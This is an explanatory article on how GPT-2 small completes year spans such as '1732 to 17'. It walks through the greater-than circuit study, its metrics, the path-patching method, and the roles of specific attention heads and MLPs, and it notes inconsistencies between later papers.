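# How GPT-2 small predicts a later year: the greater-than circuit

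## What is the task, and how well does GPT-2 small do it?

The greater-than circuit is a set of components that GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, relies on to complete a span of years. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model gives most of its probability to two-digit endings above 32, so that the war ends after it began. It learned to do this from ordinary text, without being trained specifically to compare numbers. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced the behaviour to particular parts of the network, and other researchers have since used the same task to try out their own methods.

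This research covers only one sentence pattern in one small model, but it bears on a question that comes up with every language model that gets sums right. Has the model learned something like a rule for comparing numbers, or has it memorised which end years may follow each start year? Looking for an answer inside the network requires knowing how the network is built and what task the researchers gave it.

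### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small is the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model page, OpenAI collected 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and trained the model to predict the next word, without human labels. OpenAI removed all Wikipedia pages, so anything the model learned about wars, dynasties and their dates came from other web pages.

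The model works on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The prompt about the war is twelve tokens long, and its start year, 1732, is split into "17" and "32". Hanna and colleagues write XX for the first two digits of the start year (the century, here 17) and YY for the last two (here 32). The prompt ends with a second "17". The model predicts the rest of the end year at the position of this last token, called the end position.

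At every token position the model keeps a running vector, a list of several hundred numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token and its place in the prompt. Then it goes through twelve layers, and each layer adds to it twice:

- First come the layer's twelve attention heads. A head takes information from the vectors at earlier positions and adds it to the vector at its own position. The heads of a layer work independently of one another and their outputs simply add up.
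- Then comes the layer's MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), a block of 3,072 units called neurons. An MLP has no access to other positions. It takes the vector at one position, computes something from it, and adds the result back at the same position.

After the twelfth layer, the model rescales the vector at the end position and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final vector is a sum of everything the heads and MLPs have added, each component contributes to each logit, and researchers can try to work out how much.

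In the year prompt, the "32" sits four positions before the end position. The MLPs at the end position cannot read it directly, so an attention head has to move the information there before they can use it.

We can draw the model's computation as a graph whose nodes are components, such as the 144 attention heads and the 12 MLPs. An edge runs from one component to another if the first component's output is part of the second's input. A circuit is a piece of this graph that is responsible for some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used that definition in *Interpretability in the Wild*, an earlier study of how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that produces most of this behaviour. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit a little more strictly, as a *minimal* subgraph that *suffices*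 to compute the task. It should contain no unnecessary parts, and it should produce the right behaviour even when the rest of the model doesn't contribute.

The year task was worth studying because it differs from the Mary and John task, where the choice is between two names. The year prompt has about a hundred candidate endings, and the correct ones depend on the start year. Wang and colleagues had also concentrated on attention heads and left a closer look at the MLPs to later work.

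### The study, and why it used a small model

The greater-than project began in REMIX, a month-long programme on mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by what its parts compute. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, first ran the programme in the winter of 2022–23 and asked participants to explain behaviours of small models such as GPT-2 small. Redwood hoped that mature versions of these methods would one day distinguish a system that behaves well in training from one that behaves equally well only in order to deceive. It also acknowledged that researchers had so far explained almost no interesting behaviour of any model, even models far smaller than the leading ones.

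Michael Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Ollie Liu, of the University of Southern California, ran the first experiments. Hanna carried out the final set, and Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the Mary and John study, supervised. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine learning conference. In the proceedings abstract, Hanna and colleagues describe the mechanism as "complex but general". Another version of the paper has only "complex", omitting the words that address whether the model uses a rule or memory.

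Hanna and colleagues wanted to look inside a model that had learned from ordinary text, and using a small one made the experiments practical. Most earlier studies of mathematics in pre-trained language models had measured what the models get right, without examining how they work inside. Most researchers who did look inside had used models trained directly on the task being studied, such as toy models that learn only modular addition. Hanna and colleagues' main method, path patching, feeds altered input along chosen connections and measures how the prediction changes. They had to repeat it for one component after another, and in one MLP for each of the 3,072 neurons. With GPT-2 small, all the final experiments together took less than 24 hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

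A model the size of GPT-2 small cannot do much mathematics, so the task had to be easy. Hanna and colleagues write that, to find a circuit, one also needs a task with a clear line between right and wrong answers, and the model must produce the answer in a single pass, which in practice means a single token. The model also has to be able to do the task, or at least behave consistently on it, because otherwise there may be no circuit to find. A span of years meets all of these conditions. The comparison also sits in a natural sentence, so GPT-2 small has to continue a line of prose, which is what OpenAI trained it to do.

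### The prompts

Every prompt follows the template "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". Hanna and colleagues filled it automatically, drawing the nouns from a pool of 120 words for things that can have a duration. They found these words with FrameNet, a database of English word meanings. The pool includes "siege", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", but also "coma", "notoriety" and "unemployment". Some of the resulting sentences are odd, such as "The outcome lasted from the year 1453 to the year 14". The pool contains "warfare" but not "war", so the dataset cannot produce the study's most quoted sentence, which is about a war.

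Hanna and colleagues use start years with centuries from 11 to 17 and last two digits from 02 to 98. Seven centuries with 97 years each make 679 start years, the same number as in the *greater than* dataset Hanna published on Hugging Face. But they describe the years in the 10,000 prompts behind the baseline scores as drawn at random from "the 768 valid years from 1000 to 1899", which must be a different pool. The mismatch probably matters little for the conclusions, since the prompts are of the same kind, but it will affect anyone trying to reproduce the exact scores.

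The limits of 02 and 98 come from the way GPT-2 splits text into tokens. Its tokenizer uses byte-pair encoding, which merges characters into longer chunks when they often occur together. Frequent strings, including numbers, therefore get their own tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist found in *bpe blues +* that 95.7% of four-digit numbers become two tokens, while multiples of 100 up to 2100 stay whole. *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) maps the first 10,000 integers and shows that the years from 1930 to 2020 are also single tokens. Numbers that split in two don't always split in the middle. For example, 2249 becomes "2" and "249", 2250 becomes "22" and "50", and 2251 becomes "225" and "1".

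The tokenizer has a "00" token, but in ordinary text it always turns the year 1700 into a single token, so "17" is never followed by "00". If a prompt ends in "17" and the model gives "00" a low probability, that may therefore have nothing to do with comparing numbers. A start year of 1700 would also be a problem, because it would have no separate YY token.

Hanna and colleagues therefore removed all single-token years from the pool of start years. They also dropped the lowest and highest remaining year of each century, so that every prompt had at least one right and one wrong answer that the tokenizer could produce. In the 1700s, this removed 1701 and 1799 and left 1702 to 1798. Years ending in 01 do appear in the altered prompts that Hanna and colleagues used for path patching. The prompts also avoid the twentieth century because of tokenization, even though the model has presumably read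 most about that period.

The answer is a single two-digit token because of GPT-2's tokenizer, and newer models split years differently. On the dataset page, Hanna notes that Llama 3 splits 1742 into "174" and "2", and Gemma 2 splits it into four separate digits. For such models he proposes a two-step score that adds the probability of a later decade to the probability of the same decade times that of a later final digit. The page therefore gives whole sentences with an end year, always one year after the start. Some of the end years are missing a zero, as in "from the year 1708 to the year 179". This doesn't affect GPT-2 small, whose prompts stop before those digits, but anyone scoring a newer model on the full sentences should restore the zeros first.

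### Two measures of success

Let $p_y$ be the probability that the model gives, at the end position, to the two-digit year $y$. The main measure is the probability difference:

$$\sum_{y > \mathrm{YY}} p_y \; - \; \sum_{y \leq \mathrm{YY}} p_y$$

It is the total probability of the valid endings minus the total probability of the invalid ones, and it runs from −1 to 1 (or −100% to 100%). The start year itself counts as invalid, although a real siege can of course begin and end in the same year. The second measure is cutoff sharpness, which compares the two years on either side of the start year:

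$$p_{\mathrm{YY}+1} - p_{\mathrm{YY}-1}$$

Take an invented distribution for a prompt with YY = 32.

| Continuation | Probability | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 00 to 30 | 3% | invalid |
| 31 | 1% | invalid |
| 32 | 3% | invalid |
| 33 | 10% | valid |
| 34 to 50 | 60% | valid |
| 51 to 99 | 18% | valid |
| any other token | 5% | neither |

The valid endings add up to 88% and the invalid ones to 7%, so the probability difference is 81%. The cutoff sharpness is 10% minus 1%, or 9%. The 5% on other tokens is in neither sum, but it limits the probability difference to 95%.

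A model that spread its probability evenly over the hundred endings from 00 to 99 would score 34% on this prompt, because 67 of the endings are above 32 and the other 33 are not. It would do badly on prompts with late start years, and its average over all start years from 02 to 98 would be −2%, so a high average cannot come from guessing at random.

A model can also get a high probability difference while ignoring the start year. For example, a model that always answers 99 gets a probability difference of 100% every time, because no start year in the dataset is later than 98. Hanna and colleagues added cutoff sharpness to catch such cases. The model that always answers 99 has a sharpness of zero for every start year up to 97, because it gives no probability to the year just before or just after the start year. Its sharpness is above zero only at 98, where 99 is the next year.

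Hanna and colleagues point out that cutoff sharpness has no intrinsic connection with greater-than. A model that always answered with the year ten years after the start year would make no mistakes, provided the answer stayed within the century, but its sharpness would be zero. A model that always added one to the start year would get the maximum score on both measures, though this would be closer to counting than to comparing. Both measures therefore need to be read alongside the whole distribution.

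Hanna and colleagues used the probability difference because they needed a measure that responds to small changes, although a count of right answers would have been easier to explain. Changing a single one of the 144 heads may well shift some probability from valid to invalid years without changing the most probable answer. That shift lowers the probability difference but leaves the count of right answers the same.

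### What GPT-2 small does with the prompts

Hanna and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts, each with a random noun and a random start year. They averaged the model's predictions for each value of YY from 02 to 98 and plotted them as a heatmap of start years against candidate endings. The model assigns little probability to endings up to and including YY and a lot to those just above it, so the heatmap has a sharp edge that moves with the start year.

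The average probability difference was 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3%. On average, then, the valid endings received between 81.7% and about 91% of the probability, and the invalid ones at most about 9%. Performance varied between prompts. No prompt can score above 100%, which is only 18.3 points above the average, so with a standard deviation of 19.3 points, some prompts must have scored below about 62%.

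Cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.2%. This is on a different scale from the 81.7% figure. If a model shared 90% of its probability equally among the fifteen or twenty years after the start year, each would get between 4.5% and 6%. The step up from nearly zero at the cutoff could not be much higher than that, so the 6.0% average is what one would expect from a sharp cutoff. The standard deviation is larger than the average, so the height of the step varies a great deal between prompts. Part of this variation probably comes from the number of valid endings that share the probability, which is only four after 1795 but 89 after 1710.

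The model did better still when only its most probable continuations were counted. The top continuation was valid in every case, as were 98.6% of the top five. Some misses in the top five are unavoidable, because start years from 95 to 98 have fewer than five valid endings. If start years were spread evenly from 02 to 98, these misses would make up about 2% of top-five continuations. Hanna and colleagues report slightly fewer, 1.4%, so their pool may have held fewer late years, or they may have counted differently. In either case there is little sign of avoidable error. Sampling from the model's probabilities would still occasionally give an invalid end year, though always taking the most probable continuation would not.

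These scores are for prompts where a later year is correct, so GPT-2 small could do well on them by preferring later years without understanding the sentence. It also favours later years in some prompts that call for an earlier one.

The probabilities drop once the ending is 15 to 20 years after the start. If the model only compared two numbers, 99 would be as likely an ending as 33 for a war that began in 1732. Hanna and colleagues think the drop likely reflects the training data. Wars, dynasties and pilgrimages have typical lengths, which the model may have learned, and few of the things in the noun pool last sixty years. This explanation is plausible, but the heatmap can't confirm it because each average pools all the nouns. A better test would be whether the drop comes later for "dynasty" than for "pilgrimage". The drop does show that the prediction involves more than a "greater-than"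 comparison, which describes the edge at the start year well but doesn't explain the slow decline in later years.

The template also helps the model by supplying the second "17", which settles the century and leaves only the last two digits open. To test how much this matters, Hanna and colleagues removed the final XX from the prompts, so that each ended at "to the year", and ran them again. A continuation now counted as valid if it was a two-digit century no earlier than XX, such as "17" or "18", or a single-token year no earlier than the start year, such as "1800". The 100 most probable tokens together held 95% of the probability, and 94% of that, or 89% of the total, was on valid continuations. So GPT-2 small mostly gets the century right without being given it. The test is lenient, though, because a bare "17" counts as valid whatever digits the model would have put after it.

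## Which attention heads and MLPs does the prediction depend on?

Hanna and colleagues used path patching to find which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs the end-year prediction depends on. They found that it depends mostly on seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the four MLPs in layers 8 to 11. The heads move information about the start year to the end position, where the MLPs use it to raise the probability of later years.

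### How path patching works

The simplest way to check whether a component matters is to swap its output for one from a different prompt and see whether the prediction gets worse. This is called an interchange intervention. But the swap also changes the input to every later component. For example, swapping MLP 10's output changes the input to the attention heads and the MLP of layer 11. If the prediction gets worse, we can't tell from this alone whether the cause is MLP 10's direct effect on the logits or its effect on layer 11.

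Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their study of the Mary and John task, alters only the connections that the researcher picks. Measuring the direct connection from MLP 10 to the logits takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the normal prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and store what every component adds at the end position.
2. Run the model on the same prompt with 1701 in place of 1732, and store what MLP 10 adds this time.
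3. Return to the normal run and compute the logits again, using MLP 10's output from the 1701 run. Layer 11 still receives MLP 10's normal output, so its heads and its MLP do exactly what they did before.
4. Compare the probability difference with that of the untouched model.

This is possible because the final vector is simply the sum of the embedding $e$ at the end position and the output $o_c$ of each component $c$:

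$$r = e + \sum_c o_c$$

Patching the direct connection from MLP 10 changes one term of the sum:

$$r' = r - o_{\text{MLP 10}} + o^{01}_{\text{MLP 10}}$$

The superscript 01 marks the output from the 1701 run. The model then computes its logits from $r'$ as usual. If the prediction gets worse, the change to MLP 10's direct contribution must be the cause, because nothing else changed.

The same idea works for longer paths. Suppose we already know that MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, and we want to know how much MLP 10 depends on the attention heads of layer 10. We give MLP 10 an input in which only those heads' contribution comes from the 1701 run, and let it recompute its output. The new output goes to the logits and to MLP 11, which also recomputes its output. The heads' direct contribution to the logits stays normal, so any change in the score must have passed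 through MLP 10.

### Why the altered prompts start in 01

Hanna and colleagues copied each normal prompt and replaced only the last two digits of the start year with 01. They call these altered prompts the 01-dataset.

With a start year of 1732, a helpful component raises the endings above 32. Given 1701 as its input instead, it raises the endings above 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 32, so the probability difference clearly falls. A late start year would make a much worse test. If the altered prompt began in 1798, a component might raise only the ending 99, which is a valid answer to every prompt in the dataset, so the probability difference could stay high even if the component was essential.

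More generally, the researchers recommend that an altered prompt have the same length as the normal one and differ from it by only one or two tokens. It should have a different correct answer but still belong to the same kind of task. For a study of how a model recalls facts, they suggest pairing "Paris is the capital of" with "Rome is the capital of". "Paris is in" would be a worse partner because it doesn't make clear which fact the model should recall.

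The 01 prompts fit this advice. GPT-2 small still has to complete a span of years, so it presumably uses the same components to process a different number. Setting a component's output to zero would be a cruder test, because it would also remove any output unrelated to the start year.

This choice also limits the search to components that carry information about the start year to the answer. A component that gives the same output for 1732 and 1701 has no effect when patched, however much the model needs it. The model may well have components that make it expect two digits, or that detect that the sentence is about a span of time, and the search would miss them. The search is also less sensitive for early start years. Replacing 1702 with 1701 makes only one wrong ending look right, so most of the evidence comes from prompts with later start years.

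### The search, from the prediction backwards

To save computation, the researchers ran the search on 490 prompts, about five for each start year. They began at the logits and worked back towards the input. They first patched the direct connection from each of the 156 components to the logits, one at a time. They did this only at the end position, since components at other positions have no direct effect on the prediction. They left out the embedding of the last token, "17", because it contains no information about YY.

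The largest effects came from MLPs 8 to 11 and one attention head, a9.h1. Since the MLPs depend on attention heads for the start year, Hanna and colleagues then looked for the components that act through each of the four MLPs, starting with MLP 11.

| Step | Connections patched for each component C | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the logits | MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11; a9.h1 |
| 2 | C to MLP 11, then to the logits | MLPs 8, 9 and 10 |
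| 3 | C to MLP 10, then to the logits directly and through MLP 11 | MLPs 8 and 9 |
| 4 | C to MLP 9, then to the logits by every route through the later MLPs | MLP 8; a9.h1 |
| 5 | C to MLP 8, then to the logits by every route through the later MLPs | a5.h1, a5.h5, a6.h9, a7.h10, a8.h8 and a8.h11 |

Working backwards keeps the routes manageable. MLP 11 can affect the prediction only by adding to the final vector. MLP 10 has two routes, since it can also act through MLP 11. The number doubles with each step back, so MLP 9 has four routes and MLP 8 has eight. By the time the researchers reached MLP 8, they knew that MLPs 9, 10 and 11 mattered, so they could include every route through them.

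Each of the later MLPs depends mainly on the MLPs before it. Attention heads are among the main inputs only for MLPs 8 and 9. Head a9.h1 can feed MLP 9, although both are in layer 9, because a layer's attention heads run before its MLP. Many of the heads also had weak direct effects on the logits, so the researchers added those connections to the circuit. The resulting circuit has seven heads and four MLPs, with connections from the heads to the MLPs, from earlier MLPs to later ones, and from all eleven components to the logits.

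Transcoders, a different tool from path patching, offer some independent support for a9.h1. A transcoder is a wider, sparsely active substitute that researchers train to imitate an MLP, so that its hidden units, called features, are easier to interpret. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used this method on the same task and found that a9.h1 carries information from features in earlier layers to the important features of MLP 10.

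The search has two limitations. Hanna and colleagues picked out the strong effects from heatmaps without stating a numerical cutoff, so another researcher might have kept a slightly different set of heads. They also patched one component at a time, which can hide a component that has a substitute. In the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues found heads that compensate when other heads stop working. Path patching avoids part of this problem, because components off the chosen path keep their normal input and so cannot compensate. But if two heads supply the same information in parallel, patching either one alone may still have little effect. Testing all the chosen components together is a better check on whether the search missed something important.

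### Where the heads get the start year

The circuit so far begins with attention heads that somehow pick up the start year. An attention head determines which positions it attends to and copies information from them. We need to separate these two functions to trace the heads' inputs.

A head computes a query from the vector at its own position, and a key and a value from the vector at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight on that position. The head's output depends on the sum of the values, weighted by attention. The start year could therefore affect the output of a head at the end position by changing either the value that the head copies from the YY position or how much the head attends to that position.

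Hanna and colleagues tested the heads' values separately from their queries and keys. When they computed the values from the 01 prompts, the circuit stopped working entirely. When they computed the queries and keys from those prompts instead, performance fell by only 15% relative to the circuit. So the heads attend to the YY position largely regardless of which year is there, and the circuit's performance depends mostly on what they copy from it.

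The 15% arises because these heads' attention to the YY position varies somewhat with the year and is rather low when the year is 01. With keys from the 01 prompts, the heads therefore attend less to the "32" and pass on less of its value. For the same reason, the model's preference for later years is weaker when the start year is 01, which affects how to interpret one of the tests below.

The researchers then used path patching again, this time on the values at the YY position. The main contributors were MLPs 0 to 3 and three layer 0 heads, a0.h1, a0.h3 and a0.h5. MLPs 1 and 3 depend on all the MLPs before them and on a0.h1. MLP 2 depends on MLP 0 and a0.h1 but not on MLP 1. MLP 0 doesn't rely on any head, so it must get the year mainly from the token's embedding. The layer 0 heads take only embeddings as input, since no component comes before them.

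All of this happens at the YY position, before the information reaches the end of the prompt. In the prompt about the war, the token "32" enters as an embedding, and the early MLPs and heads process it at that position. The seven heads in layers 5 to 9 then copy the result to the end position, where MLPs 8 to 11 turn it into a preference for endings above 32.

Hanna and colleagues set aside the components that shape the heads' queries, which are different from those that shape the values. Their circuit therefore shows how the year gets from the YY position to the answer, but not how the heads at the end position come to attend to the YY position.

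### Testing the circuit

Patching components one by one produces a list of candidates. To test whether the candidates together are enough for the prediction, Hanna and colleagues ran the whole model with two inputs at once. The connections in the circuit carried information from the normal prompt, and everything else ran on the 01 prompt. The four MLPs therefore received mixed input, in which contributions from the circuit's heads and earlier MLPs reflected the true start year and those from all other components reflected 01. They returned to the larger dataset of 10,000 prompts for this test.

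This test is demanding because most of the model pushes the prediction towards answers that suit 1701. In the reverse test, the circuit received the 01 prompt and everything else received the normal prompt.

| Set-up | Input to the circuit | Input to the rest | Probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | normal | normal | 81.7% | 6.0% |
| Circuit | normal | 01 | 72.7% | 8% |
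| Circuit extended to the early layers | normal | 01 | 71.5% | 10.5% |
| Circuit altered, rest intact | 01 | normal | −36.6% | not given |

When only the circuit received normal input, the probability difference fell by nine points. This is equivalent to moving about 4.5% of the probability from valid to invalid endings, since each point moved lowers the difference by two. The model still assigns clearly more probability to later years when only eleven components pass on the true start year.

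Hanna and colleagues describe the 72.7% as 89.5% of the original score, but 72.7 divided by 81.7 is 89.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference. They may have used a baseline from a slightly different run, since 89.5% would be right if the full model had scored about 81.2%. The discrepancy is too small to affect their argument.

A ratio of this kind also treats a score of zero as complete failure, although the score can go well below zero. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) instead measures faithfulness from the score of a corrupted model. If $m(C)$, $m(M)$ and $m(\emptyset)$ are the scores of the circuit, the full model and the corrupted model, faithfulness is

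$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Hanna and colleagues' circuit scores 92% if we use −36.6% as a rough stand-in for the corrupted score. The circuit does well on either scale, but percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same floor.

Cutoff sharpness rose from 6.0% in the full model to 8% with only the circuit intact. A perfect copy of the model would have the same sharpness, so the increase isn't an improvement. It suggests that the parts left out normally soften the step at the start year, or that feeding them the 01 prompt makes it steeper.

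### What the negative score means

A score of −36.6% is much worse than −2%, the average score when probability is spread evenly over all hundred endings. If the two-digit endings together held 95% of the probability, a score of −36.6% would mean about 29% was on valid endings and 66% on invalid ones.

The score is so low because the altered circuit passes on the wrong start year. The MLPs receive 01 and make years after 1701 more likely. Many of those years are too early for a war that began in 1732, and most are too early for one that began in 1780. The rest of the model received the true start year but did not compensate for the error. This is good evidence that GPT-2 small relies on the circuit for the start year and has no equally strong route elsewhere.

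The score could have been lower. A model that ignored the real start year and always spread 90% of its probability evenly over the endings from 02 to 20 would average about −73% over the start years in the dataset, twice as far below zero as the measured score. The rest of GPT-2 small may be partly correcting for the real start year. The weaker preference for later years when the start year is 01 would also raise the score, and the test doesn't separate these explanations.

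Hanna and colleagues conclude that the circuit as a whole is necessary and mostly sufficient. Their definition requires a circuit to be minimal, but the two tests don't show this, because the results would be almost the same if the circuit included a head that did nothing. The evidence for individual components comes from the search, where patching each one had a visible effect.

### Testing the early layers and comparing other circuits

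An early version of the paper proposed the extended circuit, which includes the components at the YY position, but did not test it because the computation was too heavy. A later version tested it and found that it kept 98.3% of the smaller circuit's score, so the early MLPs and the three heads of layer 0 seem to account for nearly everything the later heads need from the YY position. The test was lenient in one respect, because the researchers had not traced the queries and so computed them from the normal prompt throughout.

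Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues rebuilt the extended circuit for *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), working from the diagram in Hanna and colleagues' paper. If they had included every connection from the earlier layers to the queries, these would have made up more than half of the circuit, so they kept only the ones from the early MLPs. Their version has 262 connections, less than 1% of the roughly 33,000 in their graph of GPT-2 small.

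On 100 prompts, this version had a probability difference of 72%, compared with 84% for the full model. That is 86% of the full score, slightly less than Hanna and colleagues' own result, but with much less help from the queries. The study also measured a KL divergence of 0.078 between the two sets of predictions. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, so the rebuilt circuit comes fairly close to the model's whole distribution as well as its total for valid years.

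A high score would mean less if many other sets of heads did equally well. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* compared circuits of attention heads and found that the hand-made ones reproduced the model better than circuits of the same size from two automated methods. One of the automated methods produced a greater-than circuit with 5.5% of the possible nodes, or about eight heads. This circuit was more faithful than at least 80% of randomly drawn circuits, even when the random ones included about 60% of the model. The researchers repeated the random draw only ten times, so the 80% is approximate. Still, a random set of seven or eight heads is very unlikely to do as well. The comparison is weaker evidence about the MLPs, because these circuits differed only in their heads.

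### Seven heads or eight?

Later papers don't always give the same list of heads. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, used the greater-than circuit to test whether an AI system could work out what each component does. They list eight heads, the seven described above and a6.h1, and attribute all eight to the original paper.

The original paper's text doesn't support including a6.h1 as the eighth head. Hanna and colleagues leave it out when they describe the search, and in an appendix they name it and a7.h11 as two heads "not observed in our original circuit". Those two appeared when the researchers gave the model a different prompt, a list of rising years to continue. The code behind the 72.7% score may still have included a6.h1, so anyone reproducing the result should run the circuit with and without it, although one extra head is unlikely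 to change the score much.

A figure caption in the same paper presents attention patterns for a7.h11 and a8.h10 as examples from the circuit, but neither head is on the list. The head numbers in the caption are most likely swapped, since the circuit contains a7.h10 and a8.h11, and the paper elsewhere treats a7.h10 as one of the relevant heads.

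## What does each head and MLP contribute?

Hanna and colleagues worked out the roles of the seven attention heads and four MLPs by checking which tokens the heads attend to and which answers each component's output raises or lowers. They then used path patching again to separate each MLP's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through later components. MLP 8 acts mostly through later MLPs, while MLP 10 mostly affects the prediction directly.

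### Where the heads attend

In the prompt about 1732, a head at the end position gives each token position $s$ an attention weight $\alpha_s$, and the weights add up to 1. Leaving out constant terms, the head's output is

$$o = \sum_s \alpha_s \, x_s W_V W_O$$

where $x_s$ is the normalised vector at position $s$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that stay the same for every prompt. A head that puts most of its weight on the "32" therefore passes on little more than a transformed copy of the vector at that position. Hanna and colleagues plotted the weights and found that the circuit's heads do attend from the end position to the YY position. This attention varies somewhat with the year, though for a7.h10 it doesn't vary linearly with YY.

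Attention weights alone are weak evidence of what a head does, because a token can receive a lot of attention and still add little to the output. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) gives the example of a text's first token, which often gets a large weight even though the heads copy almost nothing from it. To find out what the heads copy from the "32", we have to look at their output.

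Six of the heads add their copies in layers 5 to 8, before MLP 8 runs. Head a9.h1 comes after MLP 8, so only the last three MLPs can use its copy.

### How the logit lens works

In 2020, nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens as a way to see what GPT-2 would predict if it stopped partway through its layers. It multiplies the residual stream at some layer by the output matrix, which normally comes only at the end. Hanna and colleagues applied it to the output $o_c$ of a single component $c$. For a token $t$, with output vector $u_t$, the result is a dot product:

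$$\text{lens}_c(t) = o_c \cdot u_t$$

A high value means the component pushes the model towards token $t$. The researchers computed these values for the 490 prompts of their smaller dataset and drew a heatmap for each component, with start years as rows and candidate endings as columns. Blue cells mark endings that the component raises, and red cells mark those it lowers.

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a cell matters only in comparison with the others in its row. For example, a component that raised every ending's logit equally would turn the whole row blue without changing the endings' relative probabilities.

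The lens can show information that the model is passing along as well as answers it is moving towards. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and to score them at the output, so a component that raises the score of "32" adds something that resembles the embedding of "32". A later MLP could use this as a record of the start year, even if "32" is not the final answer.

### The heads mark the start year

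For the prompt about 1732, the heads raise "32" more than any other token in the vocabulary. The same happens for other start years, so the heads' heatmaps show a blue diagonal where the ending equals the start year.

Hanna and colleagues hypothesize that the heads identify the start year and pass it to the MLPs through the spike. The spike makes more sense as information for the MLPs than as a direct prediction, since a war that starts in 1732 should end later, and the probability difference counts 32 as invalid. If nothing outweighed the heads, the model would tend to repeat the start year, but it gives that year little probability.

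Path patching supports part of the hypothesis by showing that the MLPs depend on these heads and that the heads depend on the information at the YY position. It doesn't show that the MLPs use the spike itself, because a head's output also contains information that the logit lens doesn't display, including an arrangement of the years in order. A more direct test would remove only the part of each head's output that points towards "32" and check whether the MLPs still work.

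A head may also do more than one job. *Beyond Components* (2025), which studied GPT-2 small on this and other standard tasks, argues that a single head can perform several functions using separate directions of its weight matrices, though it acknowledges that it hasn't fully established what each direction causes the model to do. So "marks the start year" describes what these heads contribute to this task, and may not cover everything they do.

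### The MLPs raise later years

MLP 8 has a diagonal pattern like the heads, with no sign of raising later years. MLPs 9 and 10 do raise them. Their heatmaps show an upper triangle, because the endings after the start year are blue in each row. MLP 11 also raises later years, but only about the first 50 of them.

| Component | Pattern in the logit lens | Endings raised after 1732 |
|---|---|---|
| The seven heads | diagonal | 32 |
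| MLP 8 | diagonal | 32 |
| MLP 9 | upper triangle | 33 to 99 |
| MLP 10 | upper triangle | 33 to 99 |
| MLP 11 | band above the diagonal | 33 to about 82 |

Several MLPs with similar patterns reinforce one another, because their contributions to the logits add up and the softmax turns sums into products. A few moderate contributions can therefore produce a strong preference. As an invented example, suppose the probability is spread evenly over the hundred endings, so that the odds of a valid ending after 1732 are 67 to 33, or about 2 to 1. An MLP that raises the logits of all valid endings by 2 multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which brings them to about 15 to 1. A second MLP that does the same brings them to about 110 to 1.

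Hanna and colleagues interpret MLP 11's band as a maximum duration for the event. This fits the model's low probability for very late end years, but it can't be the whole explanation. The probabilities already drop 15 to 20 years after the start year, well inside the band. For start years from about 50 onwards, the band extends past 99 and no longer excludes any two-digit ending. Something else must make nearer years more likely, perhaps differences in how strongly MLPs 9 and 10 raise the endings within their triangles.

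Short summaries of the circuit leave out these differences. The NeurIPS poster by Hanna and colleagues gives the heads one role, "Create logit spike at YY", and MLPs 8 to 11 another, "Boost logits for yy > YY". It also lists a6.h1 among the heads, so the poster may be the source of the eight-head lists in later work. Haklay and colleagues describe all four MLPs as directly boosting every year after the start year and suppressing the rest. That description suits MLPs 9 and 10, but MLP 11 has its limit of about 50 years, and MLP 8 doesn't show the pattern at all.

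### Direct and indirect effects

The logit lens shows only how a component's output would push the answer directly, not what later MLPs do with that output. This may explain why MLP 8 matters so much to the prediction despite its diagonal pattern. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, notes a similar limitation of this kind of analysis, which considers each part in isolation although the parts interact in the full model.

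Hanna and colleagues therefore measured an MLP's direct and indirect effects separately. They patched only its connection to the logits to measure the direct effect, and only its routes through later components to measure the indirect effect. The figures below are the resulting drops in performance.

| Component | Drop when the direct connection is altered | Drop when the indirect routes are altered |
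|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8's indirect effect is almost three times its direct effect. MLP 9's direct and indirect effects are about equal, while MLP 10's direct effect is three and a half times its indirect effect. MLP 11 has only a direct effect. The MLPs therefore seem to work in stages, with MLP 8 mainly processing the start year for later MLPs, MLP 9 both passing information on and making later years more likely, and MLP 10 mostly affecting the answer directly.

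Part of this trend follows from the architecture. MLP 8 can act through three later layers and MLP 10 through only one, so we would expect indirect effects to shrink towards the end of the model. But the architecture doesn't require direct effects to grow, and they double from MLP 8 to MLP 9 and again from MLP 9 to MLP 10. This growth is better evidence than the shrinking indirect effects that the later MLPs have a different function.

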